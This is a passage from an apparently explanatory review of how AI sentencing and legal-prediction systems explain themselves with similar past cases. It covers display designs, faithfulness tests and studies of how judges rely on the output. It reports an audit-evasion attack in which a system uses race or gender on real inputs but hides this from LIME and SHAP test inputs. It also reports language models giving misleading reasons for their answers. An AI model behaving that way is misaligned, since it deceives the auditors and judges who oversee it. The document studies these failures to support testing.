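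That last rule means the judge would never see a match without some evidence for it. On 1,000 labelled pairs of Chinese cases, the best version scored 72 out of 100 for the labels and 82 for the sentences, while a baseline program scored 65 and 22. The sentence score measures agreement with people who marked the texts by hand. No judge or lawyer used the links to compare cases in this experiment.

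Such links draw attention to what two cases have in common. In the earlier Chinese example of drugs in one safe and guns in another, most sentences about the search would be linked, and the judge might overlook the one word that matters. The program also identifies important sentences that have no match in the other case, so a designer could mark those too.

### A map of similar cases

On a map, each case is a point, and similar cases lie close together. Lamy, Sekar and colleagues (2019) designed one for doctors choosing a treatment in *Explainable artificial intelligence for breast cancer*, so the evidence that follows is about doctors, not judges. *Intelligence artificielle explicable pour le cancer du sein* (Lamy, 2020), a set of slides on the project, reports that a case-based explanation may consist of 5 to 50 similar patients, while the meeting that decides on the treatment spends about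 three minutes on each new patient.

The program first finds the past patients most similar to the new one, and computes the distances between all of these patients, including the new one. It compares numbers such as age or tumour size directly. For categories it uses a medical classification, so that two types of invasive tumour count as closer than an invasive and a non-invasive one.

A flat map usually can't reproduce all these distances, as the three weapons cases show. If distance is 1 minus overlap, case A is 0.18 from the case at hand, case B 0.22 and case C 0.49. By the same field weights, A and B are 0.40 apart, A and C 0.67, and B and C 0.49. Since 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.40, A and B must lie on directly opposite sides of the case at hand. Since 0.18 + 0.49 = 0.67, A and C must too. But then B and C lie in the same direction from the case at hand, which puts them 0.27 apart instead of 0.49.

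Standard methods spread this error over all the distances, including those to the new case, which matter most. Lamy's method puts the new case in the centre and every past case at its correct distance from it. Keeping those distances fixed, the program searches for the directions that least distort the distances between past cases. For the three weapons cases, it could get all of these within about 0.03 of the true values. With 50 cases, the distortion may be much larger.

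A judge could rely on each point's distance from the centre of such a map, and Lamy draws a target behind the points to make this distance easier to see. But the distance between two past cases is not reliable. If cases A and B appeared side by side, the judge might take them for near-duplicates and read only one, when they only differ from her own case by similar amounts. Colouring the points by outcome would show her whether the nearest cases agree. The map doesn't show why a case is near or far, so Lamy combines it with a second diagram.

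### Rainbow boxes

The second diagram is a set diagram called rainbow boxes. Each case has a column, and each property that several cases share is a box across their columns. This illustration uses the five nearest cases from the custody example in the previous section. Two ended in custody (red) and three in a milder outcome (blue). The properties are invented.

| Shared property | Case 1 (red) | Case 3 (red) | Case at hand | Case 2 (blue) | Case 4 (blue) | Case 5 (blue) | Colour of the box |
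|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more convictions | ● | ● | ● | | | | red |
| Gun was loaded | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | mostly red |
| Steady job | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | blue |
| Handed in the gun himself | | | | | ● | ● | grey |

To build the diagram, the program keeps only cases with the two most common outcomes and sorts numbers into ranges. It places the columns of cases with shared properties next to each other and makes the columns of more similar cases wider. Then it uses a measure called mutual information to work out how much each property helps to tell the two outcomes apart. This determines the height of the property's box, and the program drops the lowest boxes. For example, all five men had a pistol, so "pistol" would get no box. A box that includes the case at hand takes the average colour of its past cases, with more weight for the more similar ones. The other boxes are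 grey.

Each box is an argument. The text gives the shared property, the colour shows which outcome it favours, the height shows how well it separates the outcomes, and the width shows how many similar cases support it. In the example, the boxes for convictions and for a steady job are the tallest, because each separates the outcomes perfectly, while the box for a loaded gun would be less than half as high. The system recommends the outcome whose colour dominates. The user can disagree with the recommendation by rejecting a box, so a judge who considers a steady job irrelevant would ignore the blue box.

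Rejecting boxes is an advantage over a list of percentages, but with so few cases a property can separate the outcomes by chance. The three men with jobs may have avoided prison for other reasons. Lamy also points out that the patterns hold among the similar cases but not necessarily in the whole collection. The diagram needs two classes, so someone would first have to divide sentences in months into two groups, such as "up to 12 months" and "more than 12 months". Sentences of 13 and 30 months would then have the same colour.

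Lamy and colleagues tested whether the dominant colour gives the right answer on three public data sets, with 683, 830 and 286 patients. In two of them the question was whether a tumour was malignant, and in the third whether the cancer came back. The dominant colour was about as accurate as nearest-neighbour classification, the majority rule from the custody example. A program did the reading in this test, following the steps a person is supposed to take. So the boxes contain enough information for a good answer, but a doctor might not find it in three minutes.

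The slides also report a test with 11 clinicians. Their ratings of the system averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 ("absolutely not useful") to 5 ("very useful"), and the lowest was 2.5. They found it very useful for complex patients for whom the guidelines offer no clear recommendation, but noticed that some of the "similar" patients were rather different from the new one because the collection was too small. Lamy adds that doctors need training to read the display, and that the system recommends what doctors prescribed in the past, which may not have been the best treatment. Both points would also apply to courts.

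### Listing differences without passing on the outcome

Some legal tools that use past cases are meant for lay people. JusticeBot, for example, combines rules and cases to help people explore their rights and possible next steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe JusticeBot as a forerunner of their own tool, *JudgmentLens*, which helps people without legal training read a single Chinese judgment. They designed JudgmentLens after a survey and interviews with people who had been in litigation. One participant wanted every AI interpretation to point to the exact line in the judgment, and most items in the tool now have a link that opens and highlights the source passage.

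The Similar Cases view starts with the aspects of the judgment that may be worth comparing. It then lists other cases, with the source, similarities, differences and limits of the comparison for each. It separates cases that serve as guiding rules from those that only have similar facts. The view gives no probability of success and does not apply the outcome of one case to another.

A judge could use this layout almost unchanged, and the listed differences would be the most valuable part for her. But a system that recommends 17 months can't leave out the transfer of outcomes from past cases to the new one, because its recommendation is such a transfer. The designer could at least say so next to the number, for instance with the label "average of the sentences in cases A, B and C".

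JudgmentLens labels its answers to users' questions with an "AI Confidence" rating, which indicates how well passages in the judgment support the answer. Chen and colleagues stress that the rating is neither a probability nor an estimate of correctness, but most users will probably read it as one of these. "Support in the text" would have been a clearer label.

In the main test, 16 people without legal training read one theft judgment as a PDF and another in JudgmentLens. With the tool, they took 10.4 minutes rather than 14.7 and rated their own understanding at 5.5 out of 7 rather than 4.0. They also scored 8.8 out of 10 rather than 7.8 on questions about the judgment, but this difference was not statistically reliable. There is therefore stronger evidence that the tool made readers feel they understood more than that it improved their understanding. The test also provides little evidence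 about the Similar Cases view, because the questions were about the judgment itself. No participant ranked this view as the most useful part of the tool.

There is little research on how layouts affect readers. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson note in *Cases are King* that few studies have examined what makes an explanation by past cases effective. Fürst, El-Assady and colleagues (2024) did interview nine legal experts for *Challenges and Opportunities for Visual Analytics in Jurisprudence*, asking how visual tools could support legal research and focusing mainly on German law. They found that current search interfaces give lawyers too little help with the connections between legal sources, so lawyers often have to rely on memory.

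Fürst and colleagues derive a three-phase workflow and two main wishes for software from these interviews. The software should let lawyers write down the knowledge they normally keep to themselves, and it should record the steps that led to a conclusion. They suggest trees, graphs and hierarchies for this. They think existing tools such as LegalVis help users navigate but do neither of these things. They also warn that showing the same relationships in a new format doesn't automatically help.

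The second wish fits the judge's situation well, although the interviews were about research rather than recommended sentences. If she sets case B aside because of the threat to the neighbour, a note next to case B would preserve that reason. None of the displays described so far has a place for such a note.

### Display errors and how to avoid them

**False precision.** Showing overlaps of 0.82 for case A and 0.78 for case B overstates how precisely the two can be ranked. For one of the Israeli pairs, the treatment of blank fields changed the overlap by more than twice that gap. Rounding the figures helps, as does replacing them with counts. Cases A and B both match the case at hand in four of five fields, so showing them as a tie would be more honest.

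Probabilities can mislead in the same way. LegalVis users choose how confident the model must be before a decision counts as an inferred citation. For binding precedent 10, the model found 1 such decision at a threshold of 0.99, 65 at 0.95 and 476 at 0.90. A change that looks negligible on a slider can therefore add hundreds of decisions. In a criminal investigation from 2017, the model inferred a citation of binding precedent 14 at the 0.95 threshold, but Resck and colleagues found no reason for it in the text. A designer can show how the number of results changes with the threshold, and should let users see the passages before the score.

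Many people read green as "right" and red as "wrong". In LegalVis, dark green marks sentences that strongly favoured the model's conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is correct. If a screen showed cases that agree with the recommendation in green and counter-cases in red, the judge might take the counter-cases for mistakes. Blue and orange are safer colours for showing outcomes. Colour should also have only one meaning per screen. A written label next to it helps readers who can't distinguish the colours.

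Ranked lists omit the differences between cases, and linked passages make them less prominent. The screen should list the differences first, in words, and show whether each one makes the past case more or less serious, as in "Case A: four previous convictions instead of two (more serious)". Where the record is blank, it should show "not recorded", because the judge may otherwise assume that the cases are alike on that point.

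**The screen may not show that even the nearest case is far away.** A ranking always puts some case first, even if it is a poor match. The clinicians in Lamy's test noticed the distant patients, but they might have missed them on a map that always enlarges the nearest points to fill the screen. LegalVis has a related problem. Its model learned only from decisions that cite one of ten precedents, and for each new decision it divides a total probability of 1 among those ten. Even a decision unrelated to all ten gets scores that add up to 1, so a high score may mean only that the other nine fit worse. Adding a "none of these" category would reduce the problem.

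The designer can show overlap on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 and compare the nearest case's overlap with what is usual in the collection. To find what is usual, the program measures the overlap between each past case and its closest neighbour among the others. If nine out of ten past cases have a neighbour with an overlap of at least 0.70, but the best match for a sniper rifle case is 0.51, the screen could open with "No close case found" and give both figures before it lists any case or recommends a number of months.

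## Testing whether the cases reflect what the system did

A well-designed screen makes past cases easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether the system used them to produce its recommendation. As the first section described, two systems can both show 17 months above cases A, B and C. One averages the three cases' sentences, weighted by overlap. The other uses a neural network to produce the 17 and a separate search program to find the cases.

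The averaging system's display is faithful by construction if it shows every case in the average, because a judge can calculate the recommendation from the figures on the screen. The records can still be wrong. If a language model has recorded an M16 as a submachine gun, the display accurately shows the calculation, but the calculation uses the wrong type of weapon.

The network system's display has no such guarantee. Anyone with a test copy of the case collection can tell the two systems apart within minutes by changing the sentence in case C from 8 to 30 months. The averaging system then recommends 22 months, and the network system still recommends 17. Deleting case C is a less reliable test, because the next closest case may take its place and keep the average near 17.

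This shows that the network doesn't use the collection when it makes a recommendation, but case C may still have affected the recommendation if the network learned from it during training.

### Designs between the two

A network turns a case into a series of rows of numbers and computes its output from the last row alone. A designer can have the search program compare these last rows instead of recorded fields, so that it finds the past cases that the network treats most like the case at hand. These matches reflect how the network processes the cases, but they don't mean that it learned its recommendation from them.

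The cases may also look worse to a lawyer. When Santosh and colleagues tried this kind of search with their model for the European Court of Human Rights, the articles invoked in the new case and in the cases the search found had an average overlap of 0.58. A search program they had trained specifically for this task reached 0.65.

Another design pairs the network with a case-based system trained to give the same answers. Suppose the network recommends 17 months, and the case-based system also reaches 17 months, using cases A, B and C. Those cases faithfully explain the case-based system's answer, but they explain the network's answer only if both systems reach it in a similar way. Agreement on the number is weak evidence that they do.

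*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeats an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news outlet The Markup, which had no access to Amazon's system and trained a model to imitate it. In The Markup's imitation, the most important feature was whether Amazon owned the brand, followed by the product's reviews. A second imitation was just as accurate, at 69 per cent, but ranked the features differently. These imitations were not case-based, and the researchers were promoting their own method, which needs no imitation. But a paired system for courts would have the same weakness, because the partner could match the network's recommendations while giving different weight to the facts. Developers could check for this by changing one field at a time. If changing "loaded" to "dismantled" lowers the network's recommendation by five months and its partner's by one, the partner's cases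 are a poor guide to the network.

The third option is to mix past cases into the prediction itself. In the simpler of two versions that Santosh and colleagues built, the final probability is a weighted mean:

final = λ × network's probability + (1 − λ) × neighbours' probability

Suppose the network alone gives a probability of 0.40 that the court will find a violation. Three past cases lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the new one, and the court found a violation in those at 1 and 3. A case's weight shrinks exponentially with distance, so the weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, and the neighbours' probability is (0.37 + 0.05) / (0.37 + 0.14 + 0.05) = 0.75. With λ at 0.6, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.54, so the past cases change the prediction to a violation. With λ at 0.95, it is 0.42, and they don't change the prediction. A judge would need to see λ to know whether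 the past cases changed the prediction, and even then the network's own contribution would be unexplained.

In the other version, the model and the search program are trained together, and the model learns how much weight to give each past case. The cases affect the prediction through several further layers, so no simple sum shows what each one contributed. This version predicted best. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and counts rare articles as much as common ones.

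| | Articles the applicant invoked | Articles the court found violated |
|---|---|---|
| No past cases | 73.56 | 64.18 |
| Past cases mixed into the finished prediction | 75.63 | 66.84 |
| Past cases used in training, with joint training of the search | 77.82 | 69.12 |

The gains come mostly from rare articles. A score that counts every prediction equally rose only from 70.42 to 71.74 for violations. The model's input was also statements of fact that the court finalised when it knew the outcome, so this was not a real forecast. Still, the gains are some evidence that the past cases affect the output. A list from a separate search can't provide that evidence. The researchers did not test whether the cases work as explanations.

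The search can stop matching the prediction model if only the model is updated. When the researchers trained the model further but left the search program unchanged, the score for invoked articles fell from 76.61 to 74.73. A court that updates its model would therefore have to update and retest the search too.

### Remove the cases and retrain

To find out whether cases A, B and C shaped the network, its developers can delete them from the training data, retrain, and see how far the recommendation moves from 17 months. They should repeat this with several random starts, because training runs differ, and then do the same with three randomly chosen weapons cases. If removing the displayed cases changes the recommendation no more than removing random ones, the display does not reflect which cases shaped the network. *dattri* (2024), a paper on a software library for tracing outputs to training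 data, describes retraining after removal as a gold standard for measuring influence. Retraining is also very slow, as explained in the section on overlap and importance.

A display can fail this test even if the cases it shows did influence the recommendation. Suppose the network learned from twelve nearly identical pistol cases, and the screen shows three of them. After the developers remove those three, the network still learns the same thing from the other nine and recommends 17 months as before. One solution is to look for the smallest set of training cases whose removal would reverse a yes-or-no prediction, as *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) does. If forty cases must be removed to change "custody" to "no custody", three cases can't be the whole explanation. The search doesn't always find such a set.

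Schoenegger and Roth used a check that needs less computation and adds cases instead of removing them. They trained a finished language model for one more step on the examples chosen as an explanation, and measured whether its original output became more likely than after a step on the same number of random examples. If the chosen examples make the output less likely, they support a different answer from the one they are meant to explain. A good result shows only that the examples push the model towards its output, not that the model relied on them.

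### Scramble the network

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) adapts a test that other researchers designed for explanations that highlight features. The tester uses the trained network to rank all past cases by their similarity to a new one. She then replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, which makes its predictions worthless, and ranks the cases again. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the similarity measure does not depend on what the network learned, and the display of similar cases fails the test.

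We can tell without running the test that the network system on the invented screen fails it. Its search compares recorded fields, so it would show cases A, B and C with the same overlaps even if the network produced nonsense.

Hanawa and colleagues also ran two tests of whether the examples look reasonable, which the next part describes. These are five of the fourteen measures they compared, on data that did not come from courts:

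| What the measure compares | Scramble test | Same outcome | Same hidden subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| The network's last internal layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All internal layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

All of these except influence functions use cosine similarity. The third row shows that a measure can use the network's own numbers and still fail, probably because even a random network turns similar inputs into similar numbers in its early layers. A vendor who says that the search "uses the model's internal representation" should therefore say which layer it uses.

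Hanawa and colleagues recommend comparing gradients. Two cases have similar gradients if training on either would change the network's parameters in the same direction.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls checks like the scramble test necessary but not sufficient, and describes a companion test in which developers shuffle the labels before training. For a sentencing system, they would give each past case the sentence from another case. A network trained on these data learns nothing useful about sentencing, so a display that still presents case A as the reason for the recommendation does not reflect what the network learned.

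A method can also fail the test unfairly. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which deals with highlighted features rather than past cases, a method may fail because of the chosen task or the way the testers processed its scores. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), one influence method, TRAK, gave informative results even on networks with random parameters. Some of what makes a past case influential apparently lies in the data, so even a sound method may rank the cases similarly for the trained and randomized networks.

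### Compare the outcomes

Another test is to check how often the nearest past case has the outcome that the system recommends. When the outcomes differ, the explanation looks absurd, as in "refuse, because a similar application was granted". Hanawa and colleagues classify this as a test of plausibility because users who see such an explanation may dismiss a correct prediction.

Their results show how far plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Influence functions passed the scramble test, yet the case they ranked first had the predicted outcome only 37 per cent of the time on average. The figure for gradients was 99.6 per cent, but the method itself may partly produce this agreement, because a case's gradient depends on its outcome as well as its facts.

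The score also needs a baseline. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that when outcomes are equally common, the chance that a random case matches is one divided by the number of outcomes, or one half if the outcomes are "grant" and "refuse". If 80 per cent of past defendants went to prison, a random past case will match a recommendation of custody 80 per cent of the time.

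For judges, a perfect score would be suspicious, because a designer can reach 100 per cent simply by hiding the counter-cases.

The test for subgroups is more useful. Hanawa and colleagues merged the categories in their data into two random groups, trained networks to tell only those two apart, and checked whether the nearest example came from the same original category. Their illustration is that a frog is a poor example for justifying the classification of a cat as an animal. Finding the nearest example with the last internal layer worked badly, probably because training a network to separate two groups does little to keep the categories within each group apart. Similarly, a network trained only to predict custody may treat a weapons case and a fraud case alike because both defendants have long records. Showing the fraud case to a judge deciding the weapons case would faithfully reflect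 what the network did, but she would probably think the search was broken.

### Change a detail that should not matter

Most of the tests described so far require the vendor's help. A court can run this one itself by entering a case twice, changing only one legally irrelevant detail the second time, such as the name of the town.

Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, tested models that predict whether the Swiss Federal Supreme Court will approve or dismiss an appeal. They replaced the name of the lower court with the names of other courts. The name took up about 7 words in a text of about 350, but changing it sometimes reversed the prediction. Appeals from some lower courts may well succeed more often than appeals from others, which would make the name useful for prediction even though it is no reason to allow an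 appeal.

That experiment tested the models. To also test an explanation based on similar cases, the court has to observe the recommendation and the displayed cases together.

| Recommendation | Displayed cases | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | no sign of a problem |
| changed | changed | the network uses the detail, and the display may reveal it |
| changed | unchanged | the display misses something that moved the recommendation |
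| unchanged | changed | the search uses a detail that the network ignores |

The third row is the worst for a judge. If the recommendation rises from 17 to 20 months because the police stopped the man in a different town, and the same three pistol cases still appear below it, she has no way of noticing that the town affected the recommendation.

The changed case has to look real. Rawal and colleagues repeated an attack in which the system uses race or gender for real people but not when it detects artificial test inputs. They explained such systems with LIME and SHAP, which rely on artificial inputs. In nine out of ten experiments, neither method ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 5 per cent of explanations. A real case with another real court's name swapped in, as in the Swiss study, is harder to detect than a made-up record.

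The opposite approach is to put a known reason into the system and check whether the displayed cases reveal it. *AIDE* (2024) describes a test in which developers label the training data according to a chosen rule, check that the model has learned it, and count how many displayed examples follow or break it. In a test copy of the weapons collection, they could add six months to every sentence from one town. If the new case comes from that town and none of the displayed cases does, the display has missed a known cause. Knowing the cause in advance is a great advantage over the other tests, but the result may not apply to the reasons a network learns by itself, which are probably less tidy.

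### What legal models rely on

The best-known evidence on legal models is about whether they rely on the same things as courts, which is a slightly different question. In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) trained a language model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the Convention, the model predicted whether the court had found a violation, had rejected the applicant's claim, or had received no claim. They then used two methods to score how important each paragraph of the facts was to the model. One, integrated gradients, follows the model's output as the text gradually changes from blank to complete. The other hides a paragraph and measures how far this moves the model from one outcome towards another.

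The researchers compared these scores with the paragraphs that the court referred to in its reasons. In the main comparison, the correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value, where 0 means no relation. Random scores produced a correlation of up to 0.045, and the 0.094 correlation was not statistically significant.

In one custody dispute, the model correctly predicted that the court would reject the claim of an unfair trial. The highest-scoring paragraph was about a father who had failed to hand in documents, and the court had also relied on it. The second-highest was about someone else's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which the researchers interpreted as favoring the other side.

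Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tried to erase legal concepts from the model. The method changes the model's internal numbers until a simple program can no longer use them to detect whether a concept, such as a particular factor in a fair-trial case, is present. If the model relies on the concept, its predictions should get worse. They report no significant change, with F1 falling by at most 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

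A loss of 0.26 seems large for an insignificant change. It seems to come from comparing 0.39 before erasure with 0.13 after, but the study reports only one row of scores without erasure, and that row appears to fit only one of its two sets of annotated cases. Within that set, the largest loss is 0.16, and several scores went up. There may also have been little to erase, because for 11 of the 20 concepts in the set, the program that looks for the concept already scored zero on the test cases before erasure. The results therefore give no sign that the model relied on these concepts, but the test was not very strong.

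These results compare the explanations with the court's reasoning, not the model's, so they don't show that the explanations are unfaithful. If a network decided by the name of the town, a faithful explanation would highlight the town, and its correlation with the court's reasons would be close to zero. An explanation that highlighted the loaded gun would agree with the court but be false. Near-zero correlations can mean that the model reasons differently from the court, that the method misrepresents the model, or both. The erasure result makes the first possibility more likely, because it also suggests a difference in reasoning but doesn't use highlighted paragraphs. The researchers conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

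The same applies to Valvoda and Cotterell's finding that influential past cases are rarely the ones judges cite. They checked whether the model's wrong predictions explained this. Among correctly predicted cases, the best overall correlation rose only from 0.157 to 0.183, so a model can reach the court's result largely without relying on the precedents the court cited.

High agreement with human readers would prove just as little about what the system did. Rawal and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model that predicts the outcome of Indian appeals, then compared the passages each method highlighted with those that law students had marked. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored between 0.62 and 0.77. All four explained the same predictions, so the differences come from the methods. The scores don't show which method best reflects how the model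 reached its predictions, because they measure only agreement with the students, as the researchers note. The model's input also included passages of the court's own opinion, which makes agreement easier than if it had contained only the facts.

Better predictions don't solve the problem either. In the Swiss study, two law students and a lawyer marked which sentences in 108 cases supported or opposed the outcome, and the researchers removed those sentences to see how the models' confidence changed. Techniques that made the models more accurate did not necessarily bring them closer to the experts' judgments.

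### When a language model explains the similarity

A language model can write a paragraph on why two cases are similar, which a judge will find easier to read than a column of scores. The Israeli weapons study includes one such justification, worth checking line by line, in which Claude calls two cases similar despite their different weapons.

For each case, the printed prompt gives the type of weapon, its status and where the defendant kept it. The answer mentions these but also cites a shared purpose ("conflict") and a shared use ("shooting"). At first sight, the model seems to have made up the last two.

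More likely, Bragilovski and colleagues shortened the prompt for printing, although they don't say so. They say it contains the feature values of both cases, and their records have six fields. One of the two cases also matches a record that they print elsewhere, in which the man kept an improvised submachine gun, separated from its ammunition, on his body, in the car and hidden. That record also contains "conflict" and "shooting". The three properties in the printed prompt are exactly those that the answer lists as differences, so they may have left out the fields on which the cases agree.

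The justification also mentions differences in "specific offense categorization", and this phrase has no such explanation. The record shows no field for the category of offence. The closest match in the schema is "offence circumstances", a heading for sorting sentences. The study prints only part of the schema, so such a field may exist. But a judge who read the phrase would believe that the system had compared offence categories, and there is no evidence that it did.

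The facts in a justification may all be correct without having produced the answer. The prompt asks for an analysis, then a score of 0 or 1, and then a justification. A language model generates text in order, so the analysis can affect the score but the later justification cannot. To test the analysis, the researchers could change the purpose in one record from "conflict" to "self-defence" and run the prompt again. If the score remained 1, the shared purpose was not decisive, even if the text presents it as decisive. The researchers report no such test.

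Research on other tasks gives reasons for both worry and hope. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues on two models that are now very old, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The models gave misleading reasons for their answers and didn't mention the biases that the researchers had built into the prompts.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its test assumes that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with a slightly different input. An observer sees the model's answer, once with its explanation and once without, and predicts its answer to the changed input. The paper concludes that models' explanations help with these predictions.

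This test would suit the weapons cases. In its justification, Claude calls active use of the weapon a critical characteristic and the type of weapon a nuance, so a reader would expect the verdict to change if one of the men had never fired, and to stay the same if his pistol had been a rifle. The developers can run the system on both versions and count how often such expectations are correct. An explanation that passed would help a judge foresee when the system will go wrong.

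Other researchers look inside the model. *NeuroFaith* (2025) identifies the concepts an explanation names and checks the model's internal representation to see whether each one mattered to the prediction. For one contract clause, the explanation named three concepts, including obligations after termination, and two of them mattered, for a score of 0.67. This method could directly test the phrase about offence categories, but a court that rents a closed model couldn't use it because it can't look inside the model.

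Developers can also train models to explain themselves more faithfully. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its training examples by deleting words from the input and recording how much each deletion affects the prediction. It acknowledges that nobody has access to the truly faithful explanation, so the quality of the training is limited by the quality of the deletion test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. A vendor's claim that its justifications are "faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor names the test.

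### Does the judge need a faithful account?

Someone might object that this testing is unnecessary because a judge can read the cases and decide for herself. She doesn't ask how a law librarian found a judgment, as long as it is relevant. If cases A, B and C are relevant, it makes no difference to her whether a network used them.

This is right for a search tool that recommends nothing, such as the sentencing database that Rostalski and Janal propose.

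The objection is weaker when the judge sees a recommended sentence along with the cases. Suppose the network has learned to add three months for defendants from one town, so it recommends 17 months here instead of 14. A separate search would have found the same cases A, B and C for either recommendation. Even if the cases are excellent, the judge can't discover the three added months from them.

The judge could protect herself by reading the cases and settling on a range before she looks at the recommendation. If she arrives at 15 to 18 months, she can give her own reasons for a sentence in that range and doesn't need to know why the system recommended 17. But if she arrives at 10 to 12, she has to decide whether the recommendation reflects something she missed or a mistake by the system. Cases found by a separate search can't help her decide, because they would be the same either way. With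 the averaging system, she could see that case B accounts for much of the difference and reject it because the man in that case had threatened a neighbour.

So a judge can do without a faithful account of how the system produced its number when she doesn't rely on the number, and she needs one most when she disagrees with it. A later section discusses whether the defendant is entitled to one. A designer who can't provide such an account can at least avoid implying that the number came from the cases. The network system could show the cases on a separate page under the heading "Similar past cases, found by a separate search. The recommendation of 17 months was not calculated from them."

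## Testing whether judges understand the cases and decide better

Even if cases A, B and C account for the 17 months, a judge may misread them, ignore them or accept a bad sentence because of them. Only a study with people can show which of these happens, but many such studies measure something easier to measure than the quality of decisions.

### Liking, trust, understanding and reliance

A study can report that an explanation "works" and mean any of four things.

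| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Why a good result is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | They ask whether the explanation is good or convincing | People can like the explanation of a wrong recommendation |
| Trust | They ask whether people would trust the system's future output | Trust is only good if the system deserves it |
| Understanding | They ask people to predict what the system would recommend in a changed case | A judge may know how the system works and still not check its output |
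| Appropriate reliance | They count how often people follow right recommendations and reject wrong ones | Somebody has to know which recommendations are wrong |

Understanding and trust can move in opposite directions. A judge who learns that the system adds three months to its recommended sentences for defendants from one town understands the system better but should trust it less.

A hypothetical experiment shows why the last outcome matters most. Judges make 100 yes-or-no custody decisions using a system that is right in 80 and wrong in 20. They do this once with only the recommendation and once, on comparable files, with past cases shown below it.

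| | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 6 | 14 |
| Agreement with the system | 66 | 82 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 14 = 74 | 68 + 6 = 74 |

The cases made the judges more willing to follow any recommendation. The judges followed 85 per cent of the right ones instead of 75, and 70 per cent of the wrong ones instead of 30. Agreement with the recommendations rose from 66 to 82 per cent, but the judges made no more correct decisions than before. A vendor could still truthfully report the rise in agreement, and the judges would probably say they found the cases helpful.

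The tie at 74 also depends on how often the system is wrong. If only 5 of the 100 recommendations were wrong, the same change in behaviour would raise the number of correct decisions from about 75 to 82. If 40 were wrong, it would lower the number from 73 to 63. The total from a trial is therefore a poor guide to results in a court where the system has a different error rate. The rates at which judges follow correct and wrong recommendations can be applied to any court where judges behave the same way.

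*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separately measures how often people agreed with correct AI answers and how often they recovered from incorrect ones, using logic questions from the US law school admission test. Participants saw the AI's answer alone or with an explanation by a language model, an explanation by an expert, or the AI's probability for each option. The experiment did not show participants past cases, but the same comparison would work for a display of them.

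### How people outside the law rate past cases

Research on past cases as explanations has mostly measured liking and trust. In *Cases are King*, Gates and colleagues analysed the answers of 89 people, most of them young and with a degree. Nine in ten had a background in science or technology. Participants assessed a system that predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It had a collection of 85 real cases, described by gender, build, amount drunk, food eaten and length of the visit.

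Each participant saw 12 predictions, each with one of four displays. All four displays included the most similar past case. One showed nothing else, two added a comparison with the new case (one as a table, the other as text), and the last added the nearest counter-case. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave good information about the system's decision-making, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

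All the displays got favourable ratings on average, but the one with the counter-case was rated lowest. The display with the table scored about 0.4 points higher than it for good information and 0.3 points higher for trust. Adding a table or text to the nearest case made no reliable difference compared with showing the case alone. Having the system ask for the facts one at a time, which would have let people follow its search, also made no difference.

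These results don't show that designers should leave out counter-cases. About half of the 12 predictions were wrong, and the researchers did not tell participants. When a system is wrong that often, a display that lowers trust in it may well be the best of the four. The study can't show whether it is, because participants rated the system but never had to decide whether to follow it. Gates and colleagues also suggest that experts might make more use of counter-cases in a harder field.

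An older experiment they describe, by Dónal Doyle and colleagues, weakly supports this suggestion. It covered three health-related tasks, including whether to admit patients with bronchiolitis to hospital. Counter-cases had little effect overall, but participants found them useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong, which is when a judge most needs help.

Two other experiments in their summary come closer to measuring understanding, though neither is evidence about judges. One, with 184 people, found that similar cases mainly affected how participants pictured a system's mistakes. The other, on blood alcohol, found that counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions of the system's output slightly more than causal ones did. It also raised the worry that people overestimate how well they understand causes.

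### Eight judges and a risk score

The closest study of sitting judges tested hypothetical changes to a defendant instead of past cases. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) interviewed eight US state court judges with 3 to 26.5 years on the bench. All came from districts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The PSA turns nine facts, such as age and earlier failures to appear in court, into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest. A local table converts the scores into a recommendation, which the study labelled from A (least restrictive) to F.

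The researchers created realistic defendant profiles from the records of an Iowa county. For each one, a judge read the facts and the recommendation, thought aloud and made a decision. She then saw a list of single changes to the facts that would have led to a milder or stricter recommendation, such as one failure to appear instead of two, and could revise her decision. The sessions lasted about an hour, and judges completed 4.4 cases on average.

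All eight judges at first mistook the changes for new facts about the defendant, even though the first four had already been given a tutorial and comprehension questions. One judge saw the lists of milder and stricter outcomes side by side and reported being "at an impasse" because they could not both be true. Others asked what the extra pending charge was for, a question with no answer because the PSA treats all pending charges alike.

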